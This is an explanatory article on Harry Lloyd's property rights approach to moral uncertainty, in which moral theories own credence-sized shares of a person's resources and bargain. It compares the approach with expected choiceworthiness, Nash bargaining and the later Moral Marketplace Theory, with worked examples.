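# Harry Lloyd's property rights approach to moral uncertainty

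## Splitting a donation between two moral theories

The property rights approach to moral uncertainty is a proposal about how a person should act when she is unsure which moral theory is true. It treats each theory she takes seriously as an imaginary person who owns part of her money and time, and it derives what she should do from what those owners would do with their shares. The philosopher Harry R. Lloyd set out the approach in a working paper, *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), which he wrote for the 2022 summer research fellowship of the Happier Lives Institute, which researches wellbeing. The institute and the Forethought Foundation funded him.

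The paper begins with a case that Lloyd calls Distribution. A woman named J works in investment banking so that she can give most of her lifetime earnings to charity. She has 60% credence (degree of confidence) in a moral theory on which global health charities are by far the best use of the money, and 40% in a theory on which it is by far best to benefit future generations by fighting climate change. Each theory ranks the other's best option second, and they agree on everything else, including where J should work and what she should eat. J also knows exactly what her money would achieve in either cause, so more evidence about those effects would not help her decide.

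In one sense, what J ought to do depends on which theory is true. Lloyd asks what J ought to do in another sense, which he calls what is appropriate. Suppose someone believes that animal suffering does not matter morally but is not quite sure. Eating tofu is permissible whether or not she is right, while eating foie gras is permissible only if she is right, so something seems amiss if she chooses the foie gras. Following William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, Lloyd defines the appropriate choice as the one that would be rational for a morally conscientious person, who cares about doing right and cares more about grave wrongs than small ones. Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty affects what one should do in this way, but Lloyd does not address that dispute.

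An obvious answer to J's problem is to give 60% of the money to global health and 40% to future generations. Lloyd calls this response Proportionality. It generalizes to the view that someone with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. He finds it intuitively compelling but argues that no theory of appropriateness in the literature at the time supported it.

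### What the older rules recommend

The simplest rule is My Favourite Theory, which Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended in 2014. It tells you to act on the theory in which you have most credence, so J would give everything to global health. The rule can give odd results when credence is divided among many theories. Imagine 98 theories, each with 1% credence, that rank option A best and B worst, and one further theory with 2% credence that reverses the order. My Favourite Theory selects B. A variant called My Favourite Option avoids this by adding up the credence behind each option, so it selects A by 98% to 2%. In Distribution, only one theory supports each charity, so the variant also gives everything to global health.

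Both rules ignore how much is at stake, so many philosophers have turned to a third, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). An action's choiceworthiness, according to a moral theory, is the strength of the moral reasons for doing it. MEC averages an action's choiceworthiness across theories, weighting each theory by the person's credence in it, and selects the action with the highest average. Lloyd gives an example in which a theory with 51% credence scores three options at 10, 9 and −10, while a theory with 49% credence scores them at −10, 9 and 10. The two favourite-based rules select the first option, which has a 49% chance of being terrible and averages only 0.2. MEC selects the middle option, which averages 9.

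That caution disappears when the choice is how to divide a sum of money. Let h be the percentage of J's donations that goes to global health. Lloyd supposes that on the health theory a dollar for health does five times as much good as a dollar for future generations, and that on the other theory the ratio is the reverse. The health theory then scores J's giving at 5h + (100 − h) = 100 + 4h, and the future theory scores it at h + 5(100 − h) = 500 − 4h. The weighted average is

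0.6(100 + 4h) + 0.4(500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h.

Each percentage point given to health adds 0.8 to the average, so it rises from 260 when health gets nothing to 308 at the proportional split and 340 when health gets everything. MEC therefore recommends giving everything to health. With these numbers, J would move her whole fortune from one cause to the other if her credence in the health theory fell from 51% to 49%. The calculation also requires the two theories' scores to be on a common scale, an assumption Lloyd rejects.

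MEC can recommend a split if money does less and less good as a cause receives more of it. But the split would match J's credences only if the returns diminished at exactly the right rate, and Lloyd calls any such match a coincidence.

### A bargain between theories

One earlier proposal comes much closer to 60/40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model the theories as parties to a negotiation. They keep the bargaining from an older model, the moral parliament, in which delegates both negotiate and vote, and they drop the voting. To predict the bargain they use a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool of economics. For two theories, it selects the option that maximises

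(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂.

Here u₁ and u₂ are the option's values on the two theories, and p₁ and p₂ are the person's credences in those theories. d₁ and d₂ are the values, on each theory, of the disagreement point, which is what happens if the bargainers fail to agree. The formula multiplies the bargainers' gains from agreeing, with the credences as exponents, so a theory with more credence has more influence on the outcome.

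Real negotiators usually know what follows if talks collapse. Theories in someone's head do not, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the task is to find a disagreement point that makes the resulting theory satisfactory. They offer three candidates without choosing among them:

- **Random dictator:** a lottery picks one theory, with chances equal to the credences, and that theory's favourite option wins outright.
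- **Anti-utopia:** each theory gets the lowest value that any available option has on that theory, even if no single option is that bad for all of them.
- **Doing nothing:** the outcome if the person does not act, or some other fixed point that does not depend on the values of the options.

When value is linear in money, as in the figures above, the random dictator and anti-utopia both yield 60/40. The random dictator lottery gives health an average of 60% of the money, and any split other than 60/40 would leave one of the theories worse off than the lottery. With anti-utopia, each theory's worst score is 100, so the gains are 4h and 400 − 4h, and the weighted product peaks at h = 60. Lloyd does not work through the option of doing nothing. If it means that neither cause receives any money, and that outcome is worth zero on both theories, health gets 65% on the same figures. So even in this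 most favourable case, the split depends on which of the three options is used, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave that choice open.

Lloyd's main complaint arises when value is not linear. Suppose that the health theory is averse to risk, so that its values follow the square root of h/100, while the future theory's values follow the straight line 1 − h/100. The random dictator lottery is then worth 0.6 on the health theory (a 60% chance of 1 and a 40% chance of 0). But a guaranteed 36% of the money is worth just as much, because the square root of 0.36 is 0.6. The health bargainer would accept anything from 36% upwards to escape the lottery, and the future bargainer would let health have anything up to 60%. Writing x for h/100, the formula maximises

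(√x − 0.6)^0.6 × (0.6 − x)^0.4,

which peaks at x ≈ 0.499. Health gets about 49.9% of the money, and Lloyd reports the result as half.

Lloyd adds that the anti-utopia version has the same implication, but his text is misleading here. Both disagreement values are now zero, so the product becomes x^0.3 × (1 − x)^0.4, which peaks at x = 3/7, or about 42.9%. Lloyd cites a proposition from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt in support, but it covers a choice between two options and lotteries over them, where the trade-off between the theories is linear. In this case, the square root makes the trade-off curved. If Lloyd meant only that the anti-utopia version also departs from Proportionality, he is right, and the departure is larger than the one he reports. MEC would come closer to 60/40 than either version, giving health 56.25%, if the two curves measured strength of reasons on a common scale.

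Lloyd sees no reason why the right division should depend on each theory's attitude to risk. He has a point in the random dictator case, since J faces no risk and the only gamble is an imaginary one that the modeller includes as a threat. His objection is weaker if the curve reflects diminishing returns to health spending. If the last dollars for health do little good according to a theory, less is lost on that theory by giving them up, and a sensible compromise might take account of that.

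The formula also works only if every theory values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, so that an even chance of 8 or 4 is worth 6. Some moral theories give extra weight to the worst outcome, and Sergio Tenenbaum has argued that the best version of deontology (the ethics of duties and prohibitions) does not average this way either. Anyone with some credence in such a theory cannot use the formula. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the restriction "a little awkward" and know of no way to remove it.

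Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not endorse the bargaining theory. In a case much like Distribution, a donor named James is unsure whether to give to poverty relief or animal welfare. The theory permits him to split the money, but if both moral theories value donations linearly, it equally permits him to give everything to one cause chosen by a weighted coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be equally happy to toss the coin, and in 2019 they tentatively preferred MEC. Their position had softened by the 2024 journal version, where they wrote of the bargaining approach that "neither is it clearly inferior".

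### Theories as owners

Lloyd's Property Rights Theory (PRT) also involves bargaining, but each bargainer starts with her own money. To apply PRT, one imagines an economic agent, which Lloyd calls a theory-agent, for each moral theory in which the decision maker has any credence. Each theory-agent is certain that her theory is true, and she ranks outcomes exactly as her theory ranks the corresponding actions. Because she ranks whole outcomes, she cares about what the other agents do with their money as well as what she does with her own.

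Each theory-agent then receives a share of the decision maker's resources equal to the decision maker's credence in her theory. She may spend her share in any way the decision maker could have, trade it, or sign contracts with the other agents about how they will all behave. When a trade would benefit both sides, a bargaining rule called Position Maximin sets the terms. Lloyd chose this rule because it uses only each agent's ranking of the possible agreements, so it can include theories that the Nash formula excludes. The process ends in an equilibrium, where the agents have no beneficial deals left to make. An action is appropriate if it is the sum of what all the agents do in an equilibrium.

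In Distribution, the health agent owns 60% of J's donations and the future agent owns 40%. Moving a dollar from one cause to the other pleases one agent and displeases the other, so they have nothing to trade. Each spends her money on her favourite cause, so J should give 60% to global health and 40% to future generations.

The square root does not affect this result. In the random dictator version, the health bargainer makes concessions because she might otherwise end up with nothing. Under PRT she is certain to keep 60% of the money if she refuses to bargain, so the other side cannot exploit her dislike of risk. Lloyd's stipulation that neither theory is risk loving also matters here, since two agents who enjoyed risk might prefer to gamble their shares against each other.

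James's coin objection still partly applies to PRT, however. If both theories are risk-neutral and J is free to randomise, a contract to stake the whole donation on a 60/40 lottery leaves each agent exactly as well off as the plain split. That contract also seems to be an acceptable outcome by Lloyd's definitions. Lloyd says he is not sure he shares the intuition behind the original objection.

After finishing his first draft, Lloyd found some of the same ideas in two blog posts by Holden Karnofsky, from 2016 and 2018, and one by Michael Plant. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) also gives theories resources in proportion to credence and lets their representatives bargain. Lloyd calls the overlap a case of multiple discovery. Lloyd, Plant and Patrick Kaczmarek later wrote a successor to PRT called the Moral Marketplace Theory.

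### Why a market?

The approach is motivated by economics. Every society has too few resources to satisfy everyone, and property rights with free exchange are one way to deal with this scarcity. The initial distribution settles who is entitled to what, and trade then moves things to people who value them more. If the traders are rational and well informed, every voluntary trade leaves both sides better off by their own standards. Markets can also settle conflicts over how people act. In Lloyd's example, he knows something embarrassing about you and wants to gossip about it. You can pay him to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and he will sign only if he values your money more than the gossip.

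He thinks a morally uncertain person is in a similar position internally. One part of her might be utilitarian and want the greatest total utility, while another might be Kantian and want to act only on maxims she could will as universal laws. The conflict often matters because resources are scarce. If J had unlimited money, she could give both causes more than they could use. A surgeon wondering whether to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others would face no dilemma if she had unlimited organs.

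The analogy gives Lloyd a reason for his disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have no such reason for theirs. If talks fail, each agent uses what she owns. But the analogy does not show that ownership should follow credence. Real markets function under many different initial distributions, and Lloyd's claim that a credence-sized share is the fair one nearly restates the intuition behind Proportionality. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) acknowledge that the successor theory "builds in" Proportionality as a default. The 60/40 result in Distribution is therefore weak evidence for PRT, and anyone who does not already find the proportional split attractive has little reason to be persuaded by it.

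Some people do not find a proportional split intuitive. One commenter on *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd's forum post announcing the paper, had the first reaction that proportionality did not seem particularly desirable, because the division should depend on how much is at stake according to each theory. Lloyd answered that trade gives a theory more influence over the choices that are most important according to that theory. Kaczmarek and his co-authors acknowledge that the intuition is "far from ubiquitous" and note that it is strongest in cases like J's, where the two charities neither help nor hinder each other and the decision is momentous according to both theories.

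### Is proportional giving a mistake?

Martin Vaeth raised with Lloyd the worry that the wish to split may be a bias. Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found in 2001 that many people spread their savings evenly over whatever funds their provider offers. Savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their money into bonds, while otherwise similar savers offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. The two groups probably aren't both investing sensibly.

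Proportional division avoids that error because the shares depend on J's credences, not on the number of charities. Adding three more health charities to her list would leave the health theory with 60%. A closer parallel is Graham Loomes's experimental finding, also cited by Lloyd, that many people divide their resources in proportion to the probabilities when they face ordinary uncertainty about facts. Doing so usually costs them money. Suppose a wheel comes up red 60% of the time and black 40%, and each dollar on the right colour pays a dollar. Staking a whole dollar on red returns 60 cents on average, while splitting it 60/40 returns 52 cents.

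Lloyd first replies that his own intuition in favour of splitting in Distribution survives reflection far better than any similar intuition about bets. This will not persuade readers with the opposite intuition, so his case depends mainly on his second reply, that a response which is irrational under uncertainty about facts may be rational under uncertainty about morality.

Many defenders of MEC deny that moral uncertainty should be treated differently from uncertainty about facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that since expected utility theory is the standard account of how to act when unsure of the facts, maximising expected choiceworthiness should be the standard account for moral uncertainty. Christian Tarsney has called it "inelegant and undermotivated" to treat the two differently without being forced to. If they are right, PRT faces a serious objection, because nobody recommends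 dividing a stake among the faces of a die in the way PRT divides a donation among moral theories.

Lloyd points to several differences, among them his view that different theories' verdicts share no common scale. Another concerns the law of large numbers. Someone who bets repeatedly on a die can expect her luck to even out, and over enough rolls, maximising expected utility is overwhelmingly likely to earn more than any other policy. But which moral theory is true does not change from one choice to the next. If J faced Distribution every year for forty years and followed MEC, she would give to global health forty times, and if the future theory is correct, she would be wrong every time.

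This removes one argument for MEC, but it does not separate moral from factual uncertainty as cleanly as Lloyd needs. Many factual questions, such as whether insects can suffer, also have a single answer that applies to every decision. A person unsure about insects cannot count on her errors to cancel out over a lifetime of decisions, yet the usual advice is still to maximise expected utility.

His other argument is that the analogy leads to a regress. Moral theories differ on how to handle ordinary risk. On some, a gamble is worth its average, and on others one should be more cautious. Suppose someone is certain that moral uncertainty should be handled in the same way as uncertainty about facts, and has some credence in each of these views about risk. She must then also have some credence in handling moral uncertainty risk-neutrally and some in handling it cautiously. This is a new moral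 uncertainty, one level up, and applying the analogy to it produces another, and so on without end. Someone who rejects the analogy can be unsure about ordinary risk but certain that PRT, say, is the right way to deal with moral uncertainty.

Someone can be certain of PRT, but Lloyd has not shown that she should be. A reader who finishes his paper 70% convinced of PRT and 30% convinced of MEC still needs a way to act on that division, so she faces the regress even if she never accepted the analogy. The regress is a problem for nearly everyone in this debate.

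The successor paper claims less. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave out the law of large numbers, move the point about moral views of risk to a footnote, and say that the differences they list are no "fatal blow" to MEC. They instead emphasise the purpose of a rule for moral uncertainty. Expected utility theory was designed to pick out good gambles, but they think a person divided between moral views needs a good compromise between them. MacAskill himself, in a 2016 paper comparing moral uncertainty to voting, described the problem as finding the best compromise. Someone who sees J's situation as a bet on which theory is true will think a 60/40 split wastes money, just as it does at the wheel. But someone who sees it as a dispute between two parties with claims on the same fortune will find it hard to accept that one of them should get nothing.

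## Trades and contracts between theories

The two theory-agents in Distribution had nothing to trade, but theory-agents usually do. Suppose one agent would sell an hour of the decision maker's working time for anything over $20, and another would pay up to $50 for it. Any price in between leaves both better off, so freedom to trade does not settle the price. The price matters because it determines how much money each agent has left to spend, and therefore what the decision maker should do. So PRT needs a rule for dividing the gains from trade.

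Economists would usually use the Nash bargaining solution, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt did and as Kaczmarek and colleagues later did in the Moral Marketplace Theory. Lloyd avoided it in 2022 because some moral theories do not provide utilities that it can use. A theory that only ranks options from best to worst, for example, does not measure the size of gains. Doubling all of one agent's utilities does not change the Nash solution, but taking their square roots can. Anyone who applies the formula therefore needs a reason to treat one set of numbers as the right description of a theory, up to a change of unit and zero point. The set of achievable utility pairs must also be convex, meaning that any average of two achievable pairs is also achievable. The accepted way to meet both conditions is to apply the formula only to theories that value a gamble at its average utility.

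### Position Maximin

Lloyd's alternative, Position Maximin, uses only the agents' rankings of outcomes. It first discards every outcome that some agent ranks below the disagreement point, and every outcome that could be replaced by one that is better for some agent and worse for none. Economists call the remaining outcomes imputations. An agent's satisfaction with an imputation is the fraction of all imputations, including that one, that she considers no better than it. Position Maximin selects the imputation under which the least satisfied agent's satisfaction is highest.

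In Lloyd's example, three agents must choose among outcomes X, Y and Z, and all of them rank the disagreement point last. Agent 1 ranks the outcomes X, Y, Z, agent 2 ranks them Z, Y, X, and agent 3 ranks them Y, X, Z. Their scores are as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Lowest score | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

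Y wins, because nobody ranks it last. Lloyd also describes the rule as a gradual retreat, in which each agent first names only her favourite outcome and then adds the next one in her ranking each round. The process stops as soon as every agent has named the same outcome. Here agents 1 and 2 both add Y in the second round, and agent 3 named it in the first.

The decision maker's credences matter only through the disagreement point and do not enter this count. An agent with a larger share can do more on her own, so she can demand more in a bargain.

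Lloyd adopts the rule tentatively, as one promising option. A long-standing argument in economics held that no acceptable rule for two bargainers could be based only on how they rank the outcomes. Sákovics (2004), in *A meaningful two-person bargaining solution based on ordinal preferences*, calls that argument misleading and gives an example of such a rule. Lloyd cites him for the point that a rule can depend on the outcomes themselves, whereas the Nash formula depends only on their utilities.

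### A contract to buy the second-best good

Distributional Jackson is a spending version of the earlier example in which MEC chose a safe middle option. A decision maker has 100 units of a resource and can spend each unit on one of three goods, X, Y or Z. She has 50% credence in each of two theories. If she buys x, y and z units of the goods, the value of her purchase is 10x + 9y − 10z according to theory 1 and −10x + 9y + 10z according to theory 2. The best good according to each theory is therefore very bad according to the other, while Y is almost as good as the best good on both theories.

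Each agent owns 50 units. If they spend separately, agent 1 buys 50 units of X and agent 2 buys 50 units of Z. These purchases cancel out, and the result is worth 0 under both theories. If the agents instead contract to spend everything on Y, the result is worth 900 under both theories.

Position Maximin selects this contract. Any plan that includes both X and Z is inefficient, since moving one unit from each to Y adds 18 to both scores. An efficient plan therefore combines Y with at most one of the other goods. Agent 2 will accept a mixture of X and Y only if 900 − 19x is at least 0, which limits X to about 47.4 units. Agent 1 sets the same limit on Z. The imputations form a line running from 47.4 units of X, through pure Y, to 47.4 units of Z. The two agents rank the points on this line in opposite orders, so the rule picks the midpoint, 100 units of Y.

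PRT is right to depart from Proportionality here, because a literal 50/50 split would achieve nothing by either theory's standards. MEC also recommends buying only Y, if the two theories' scores are on the same scale.

### Problems with counting positions

Lloyd's examples hold the list of outcomes fixed, and he does not ask what happens when it grows. Adding outcomes can change the solution even if neither agent changes her ranking of the original ones. Suppose two agents rank X, Y and Z in opposite orders, and both prefer all three to having no agreement. Y wins with a lowest score of 2/3. Now add two outcomes, V and W, that both agents place between Y and Z. Agent 1 ranks the five outcomes X, Y, V, W, Z, and agent 2 ranks them in reverse. Y now scores 4/5 with agent 1 but only 2/5 with agent 2, while V scores 3/5 with both, so the solution moves from Y to V.

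A new option has won, which may be harmless in itself. But if W and Z then drop out, Y again beats V by 2/3 to 1/3, so the choice between Y and V depends on the presence of two losing outcomes. This violates Nash's axiom of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which removing an outcome that would not have won should make no difference. Kaczmarek and colleagues list this axiom among the attractions of Nash's solution.

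V and W might be minor variants of Z, such as the same climate charity working through different offices. Agent 1 would then get almost her worst outcome because the list contained three versions of it. In *Reason-Based Choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2009) concede a similar weakness in a closely related rule, fallback bargaining. Fallback bargaining uses only the order of the options, so it can treat an option as a compromise between two others even when it seems much closer to one of them.

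Shoppers torn between two products often settle on one of them when a third, more extreme product makes it look like the middle choice. In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2012) propose the rule to model this habit as a bargain between two inner selves. They count the habit among the best-established violations of rationality, whereas Lloyd recommends a very similar procedure as the way a conscientious person should decide. His version avoids a related effect, in which adding a clearly inferior product makes people more likely to choose the product that beats it, because he discards inferior outcomes before counting.

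Wilkie and Conley's *The Ordinal Egalitarian Solution for Finite Choice Sets* (2004) gives Lloyd a partial defence. It proves that when the list of options is finite, no rule can be efficient, rely on rankings alone, treat the bargainers symmetrically and also ignore irrelevant alternatives. A rule that covers every moral theory, including those that only rank options, must therefore give up one of the other three properties. Kaczmarek and colleagues kept Nash's axiom, that irrelevant alternatives should be ignored, by restricting their theory to moral views that measure how much better one option is than another.

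When the resource is divisible, the agents bargain over quantities, so there is no list of options to add to. Lloyd must then assume that one measure of the resource is privileged, so that the midpoint between two amounts of time is the midpoint in hours and not in hours squared. That assumption seems reasonable, but changing the credences in Distributional Jackson reveals a more serious problem.

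Suppose the decision maker has 60% credence in theory 1 and 40% in theory 2. Lloyd does not consider this version, but his method applies directly. Without a contract, agent 1 buys 60 units of X and agent 2 buys 40 of Z, an outcome that theory 1 scores at 200 and theory 2 at −200. The line of imputations now runs from 57.9 units of X to 36.8 units of Z, and its midpoint is 10.5 units of X and 89.5 of Y. Compared with buying only Y, the midpoint raises agent 1's gain from the deal by 1.5%, from 700 to 710.5, and cuts agent 2's by 18%, from 1,100 to 900. Because the rule counts positions, it does not reflect how little agent 1 gains compared with what agent 2 loses. The Nash solution and MEC would both leave everything on Y. Lloyd says that PRT has plausible implications in Distributional Jackson, but that depends on the equal credences he chose.

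### Trading influence over time

Contracts can also cover future choices. In a case Lloyd calls Priorities, a decision maker has 100 units to spend now on goods D or E, and another 100 to spend later on E or F. She has 50% credence in each of two theories, and these credences will never change. Theory 1 scores her purchases at 10d + 2e + f, and theory 2 at d + 2e + 10f. The present choice therefore matters more on theory 1, and the later choice more on theory 2.

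Without a contract, agent 1 buys 50 units of D now and 50 of E later, while agent 2 buys 50 of E now and 50 of F later. The result is worth 750 on each theory. If agent 2 instead trades control of the present choice for control of the later one, the decision maker buys 100 units of D now and 100 of F later, which is worth 1,100 on each theory. Position Maximin selects this contract.

Lloyd counts this among PRT's main advantages. It illustrates his reply to the commenter who wanted the split to depend on the stakes. No one has to compare the stakes between theories, because Agent 2 only has to know that the later choice matters more to her than the present one.

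Lloyd also considers a decision maker who departs from the plan by buying 100 units of E now, when she should have bought D. He holds that she should still buy 100 units of F later, because the contract governs what is appropriate, not what she does. He thinks agent 1 has received what it paid for, since it determined which present choice was appropriate. But Lloyd defines the agents as caring about outcomes, and this outcome scores only 300 on theory 1, compared with the 750 available without any contract. It is hard to see why agent 1 would be content with determining the appropriate choice if the decision maker did not make that choice.

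### Insurance against an uncertain future

When the future is uncertain, PRT gives each theory-agent the beliefs about the future that the decision maker's evidence supports. The agents can then sign conditional contracts, which commit them to something only if a particular situation arises. Lloyd's example, Risk, again has two theories with 50% credence each. The decision maker has 100 units to spend now on goods G or H, and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 units to spend on I or J. Theory 1 scores her purchases at 2g + h + i − 16j, and theory 2 scores them at g + 2h − 6i + j. Both theories value gambles at their expected value.

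If the agents act separately, agent 1 buys G and then I, and agent 2 buys H and then J. The average score is 0 on theory 1 and 100 on theory 2. Agent 1 mainly worries that extra resources will arrive and agent 2 will spend half of them on J, which theory 1 rates as terrible.

Agent 1 can secure protection by spending her present 50 units on H, which lowers her score by 50 points and raises agent 2's by 50. In return, agent 2 promises to spend some of her possible future units on I instead of J. If the resources arrive, each promised unit raises agent 1's score by 17 points and lowers agent 2's by 7. At a 20% chance, that is an expected gain of 3.4 for agent 1 and an expected loss of 1.4 for agent 2. So agent 1 needs a promise of at least 50/3.4 = 14.71 units, and agent 2 will promise at most 50/1.4 = 35.71. Position Maximin selects the midpoint, 25.21. Agent 1 was already going to buy 50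 units of I, so the plan is to buy 100 units of H now and, if the extra resources come, 75.21 units of I and 24.79 of J. The average scores rise to 35.71 and 114.71.

### When evidence or credences change

If the extra 100 units do arrive, Lloyd says the decision maker should do what the agents would have agreed to if she had known all along that the units were coming. He rejects what he calls the Obvious Response, which is to hold agent 2 to her promise of 75.21 units of I. If the decision maker had known, agent 2 would have lost the full 7 points on each promised unit, and agent 1 would have gained the full 17. Agent 1 would have needed 2.94 units and agent 2 would have offered at most 7.14. The midpoint is 5.04, so the decision maker should now buy 55.04 units of I and 44.96 of J. Lloyd argues that theory 1 should not benefit from the decision maker's earlier ignorance, and that "the dead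 hand of her past evidence" should not govern her.

This has a drawback that Lloyd does not mention. Under the original contract, agent 1 loses 50 points if no resources arrive and ends up about 379 points better off than without a contract if they do. Under the revised terms, she still loses 50 points in the first case but gains only about 36 in the second. Weighted by the 80% and 20% chances of these outcomes, the plan that PRT ends up recommending has an average score of −32.9 on theory 1, worse than the 0 she would have had without a contract. Agent 1 signs only because in Lloyd's model she believes that everyone will strictly enforce her contracts. Yet one of his reasons for using a market was that voluntary trades between well-informed people benefit both sides.

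Lloyd extends the same treatment to changes in moral credence. Suppose that in Priorities agent 2 gives up her share of the present choice, and the decision maker then becomes certain of theory 1. Agent 2 gets nothing in return, and the decision maker spends the later 100 units on E, the good that theory 1 favours. Lloyd welcomes this result because he thinks someone who has rejected a theory should no longer have to compensate its agent for past concessions. This seems right to many people who have left a religion, for example, though others still feel bound by commitments they made as believers.

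His general rule, which covers both kinds of change, is that the decision maker should act as though she had always had her present evidence and credences. To apply the rule, one models every moral choice of her life so far. In each choice, the theory-agents receive shares that match her present credences, and they reason from her present evidence. They trade and sign contracts from the first choice onwards, and she should now do whatever they do in the latest choice.

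One reader of Lloyd's forum post objected that this rule penalises theories that save and invest. Suppose two agents with equal credence each receive $10,000. One donates hers at once, while the other invests hers until it grows to $20,000. If shares always follow credence, the agent who donated now owns half of the investment. An agent who ran up debts could also pass some of them on to the others. The problem is hard to fix. Suppose each agent kept her savings unless her credence changed, and her share then changed by the same number of percentage points. An agent who had spent heavily and held 5% of the remaining money would fall into debt if her credence dropped from 40% to 30%, even though her theory was still fairly plausible.

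Lloyd's rule gives agents shares of the decision maker's resources at each choice, and it does not set savings apart. He could reply that his model starts from the first choice of a person's life, so it could leave savings with the agent who made them and divide only new income by credence, but that would add an exception to his rule. The saver could also ask the other agent to sign away her claim in advance, but the saver would then have to pay to keep her own money.

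### Paying to learn which theory is true

Most people think that studying ethics can be worthwhile because it helps them decide what to do. MEC explains this easily. Plant doubted that a bargaining approach could. He imagines a philanthropist with 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another, who suspects that further study would leave her at 50% in each. One theory-agent would gain resources from the study and the other would lose them, so they have no shared reason to favour it. (Plant reverses which agent gains, but the difficulty is the same.)

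Lloyd's answer uses Distributional Jackson with equal credences. Before spending her 100 units, the decision maker can pay an infallible oracle to tell her which theory is true. The price is w points of choiceworthiness, on a scale the theories share. Without the oracle, she buys only Y, which scores 900. With the oracle, she spends everything on the good that the true theory ranks highest, which scores 1,000 − w on that theory. MEC therefore recommends consulting the oracle at any price below 100.

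PRT gives the same answer for a different reason. Each theory-agent is certain that her own theory is true, and so that the oracle will endorse it. She therefore expects to receive all 100 units, for a score of 1,000 − w. Both agents prefer the oracle to the contract for Y whenever the price is below 100. But the match with MEC depends on the equal credences. In the 60/40 version, agent 1 gets 910.5 from the contract, so she would pay only up to 89.5 for the oracle, while MEC would still recommend paying up to 100.

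Real study is fallible, but a version of Lloyd's answer still works. Suppose that studying favours the true theory 80% of the time, and that Plant's philanthropist updates her credences by the rules of probability. Each agent is certain that her own theory is true, so the agent with 40% credence expects her share to rise to 61% on average, and the agent with 60% expects hers to rise to 74%. Both therefore want the philanthropist to study. Plant's own example cannot arise for the ideally rational decision makers whom Lloyd assumes, because someone who expects further study to bring her credence to 50% on average should already have a credence of 50%.

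Expected shares of 61% and 74% cannot both be accurate. The agents agree to study for the same reason that two people agree to a bet when each is sure of winning. If agent 2 in Distributional Jackson shared the decision maker's doubts, she would think there was a 50% chance that the oracle would endorse theory 1, in which case all the money would go to X, which theory 2 scores at −1,000. Her average score from consulting the oracle would be −w, compared with 900 from the contract for Y, so she would refuse to consult it even if it were free.

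## Choices that cannot be divided

In the examples so far, the theory-agents have divided money and time, but many moral choices involve no resource that can be divided. For example, a surgeon either takes a patient's organs or does not. Most philosophical work on moral uncertainty concerns such choices, and Proportionality gives no advice about them.

Lloyd extends PRT to these cases with his Lottery Rule. Before each choice, every theory-agent receives a segment of the line from 0 to 1, whose length equals the decision maker's credence in that agent's theory. A random draw picks a point on the line, and whoever owns that point may take any action open to the decision maker. The agents can trade segments and sign contracts before the draw. Sometimes the draw makes no difference, because one agent has bought the whole line or all of them have promised to do the same thing if they win.

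If a resource comes in several indivisible units, the Lottery Rule holds a separate draw for each one. Suppose that J, the donor in Distribution, could only make whole grants of a fixed size. The health theory, with 60% credence, would receive 60% of the grants on average, and the typical deviation would shrink as the grants became smaller and more numerous. The deviation is about 15 percentage points with ten grants, 5 points with a hundred and half a point with ten thousand. In the limit, health gets exactly the 60% that PRT assigns it when money is fully divisible. Lloyd takes this as evidence that the Lottery Rule and proportional ownership fit together. If J instead held a single lottery for the whole sum, health would have a 40% chance of getting nothing, however finely J could divide the money.

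For a single choice, though, the Lottery Rule is the same as the random dictator, one of the disagreement points that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered. Lloyd's objection that the random dictator penalises risk-averse theories therefore also applies to his own rule whenever the agents bargain over an indivisible choice.

### Nash bargaining between owners

Kaczmarek and colleagues published the Moral Marketplace Theory (MMT) in the philosophy journal *Ergo* in August 2025. MMT keeps PRT's owners and their shares, sized by credence, but replaces Position Maximin with the symmetric Nash bargaining solution. This solution omits the credence exponents that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt used, so credence affects the result only through what each agent owns.

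The change narrows the theory's scope. MMT covers only moral theories that score options on an interval scale, where each unit represents the same amount, like degrees on a thermometer. It therefore cannot guide someone who gives any credence to a theory that merely ranks options, whereas PRT handles such theories without difficulty. Kaczmarek and colleagues say they adopt the restriction for simplicity. They note that defenders of MEC also begin with well-behaved theories and propose other rules for the rest, but they do not supply another rule for MMT.

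Their main example of a contract is a case called Procreation. Jane is giving away her life savings and has 50% credence in each of two theories. One is total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people because they add to the total of happiness. The other is anti-natalism, on which creating people seriously wrongs them. Jane can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. Both theories count the nets as a good use of money but not the best one. If f, c and m are the fractions of her savings that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the scores are

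total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m.

Without a contract, each agent spends her half on her favourite programme. The two programmes cancel out, and both theories score the result at 0. Knowing this does not help the agents, because each does better by funding her own programme whatever the other does. If the anti-natalist agent buys nets with her half, for instance, the utilitarian agent gets 6.5 from funding fertility and only 3 from buying nets as well. They need a binding agreement, and the Nash formula selects its terms. Since both disagreement scores are 0, the product of the gains is

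(10f − 10c + 3m)(−10f + 10c + 3m) = 9m² − 100(f − c)².

This is highest when m = 1 and f and c are both 0, so Jane should give everything to the malaria charity. Nets score 3 out of a possible 10, which makes them a much weaker compromise than good Y in Distributional Jackson, which scored 9. But they are still better than funding two programmes that undo each other.

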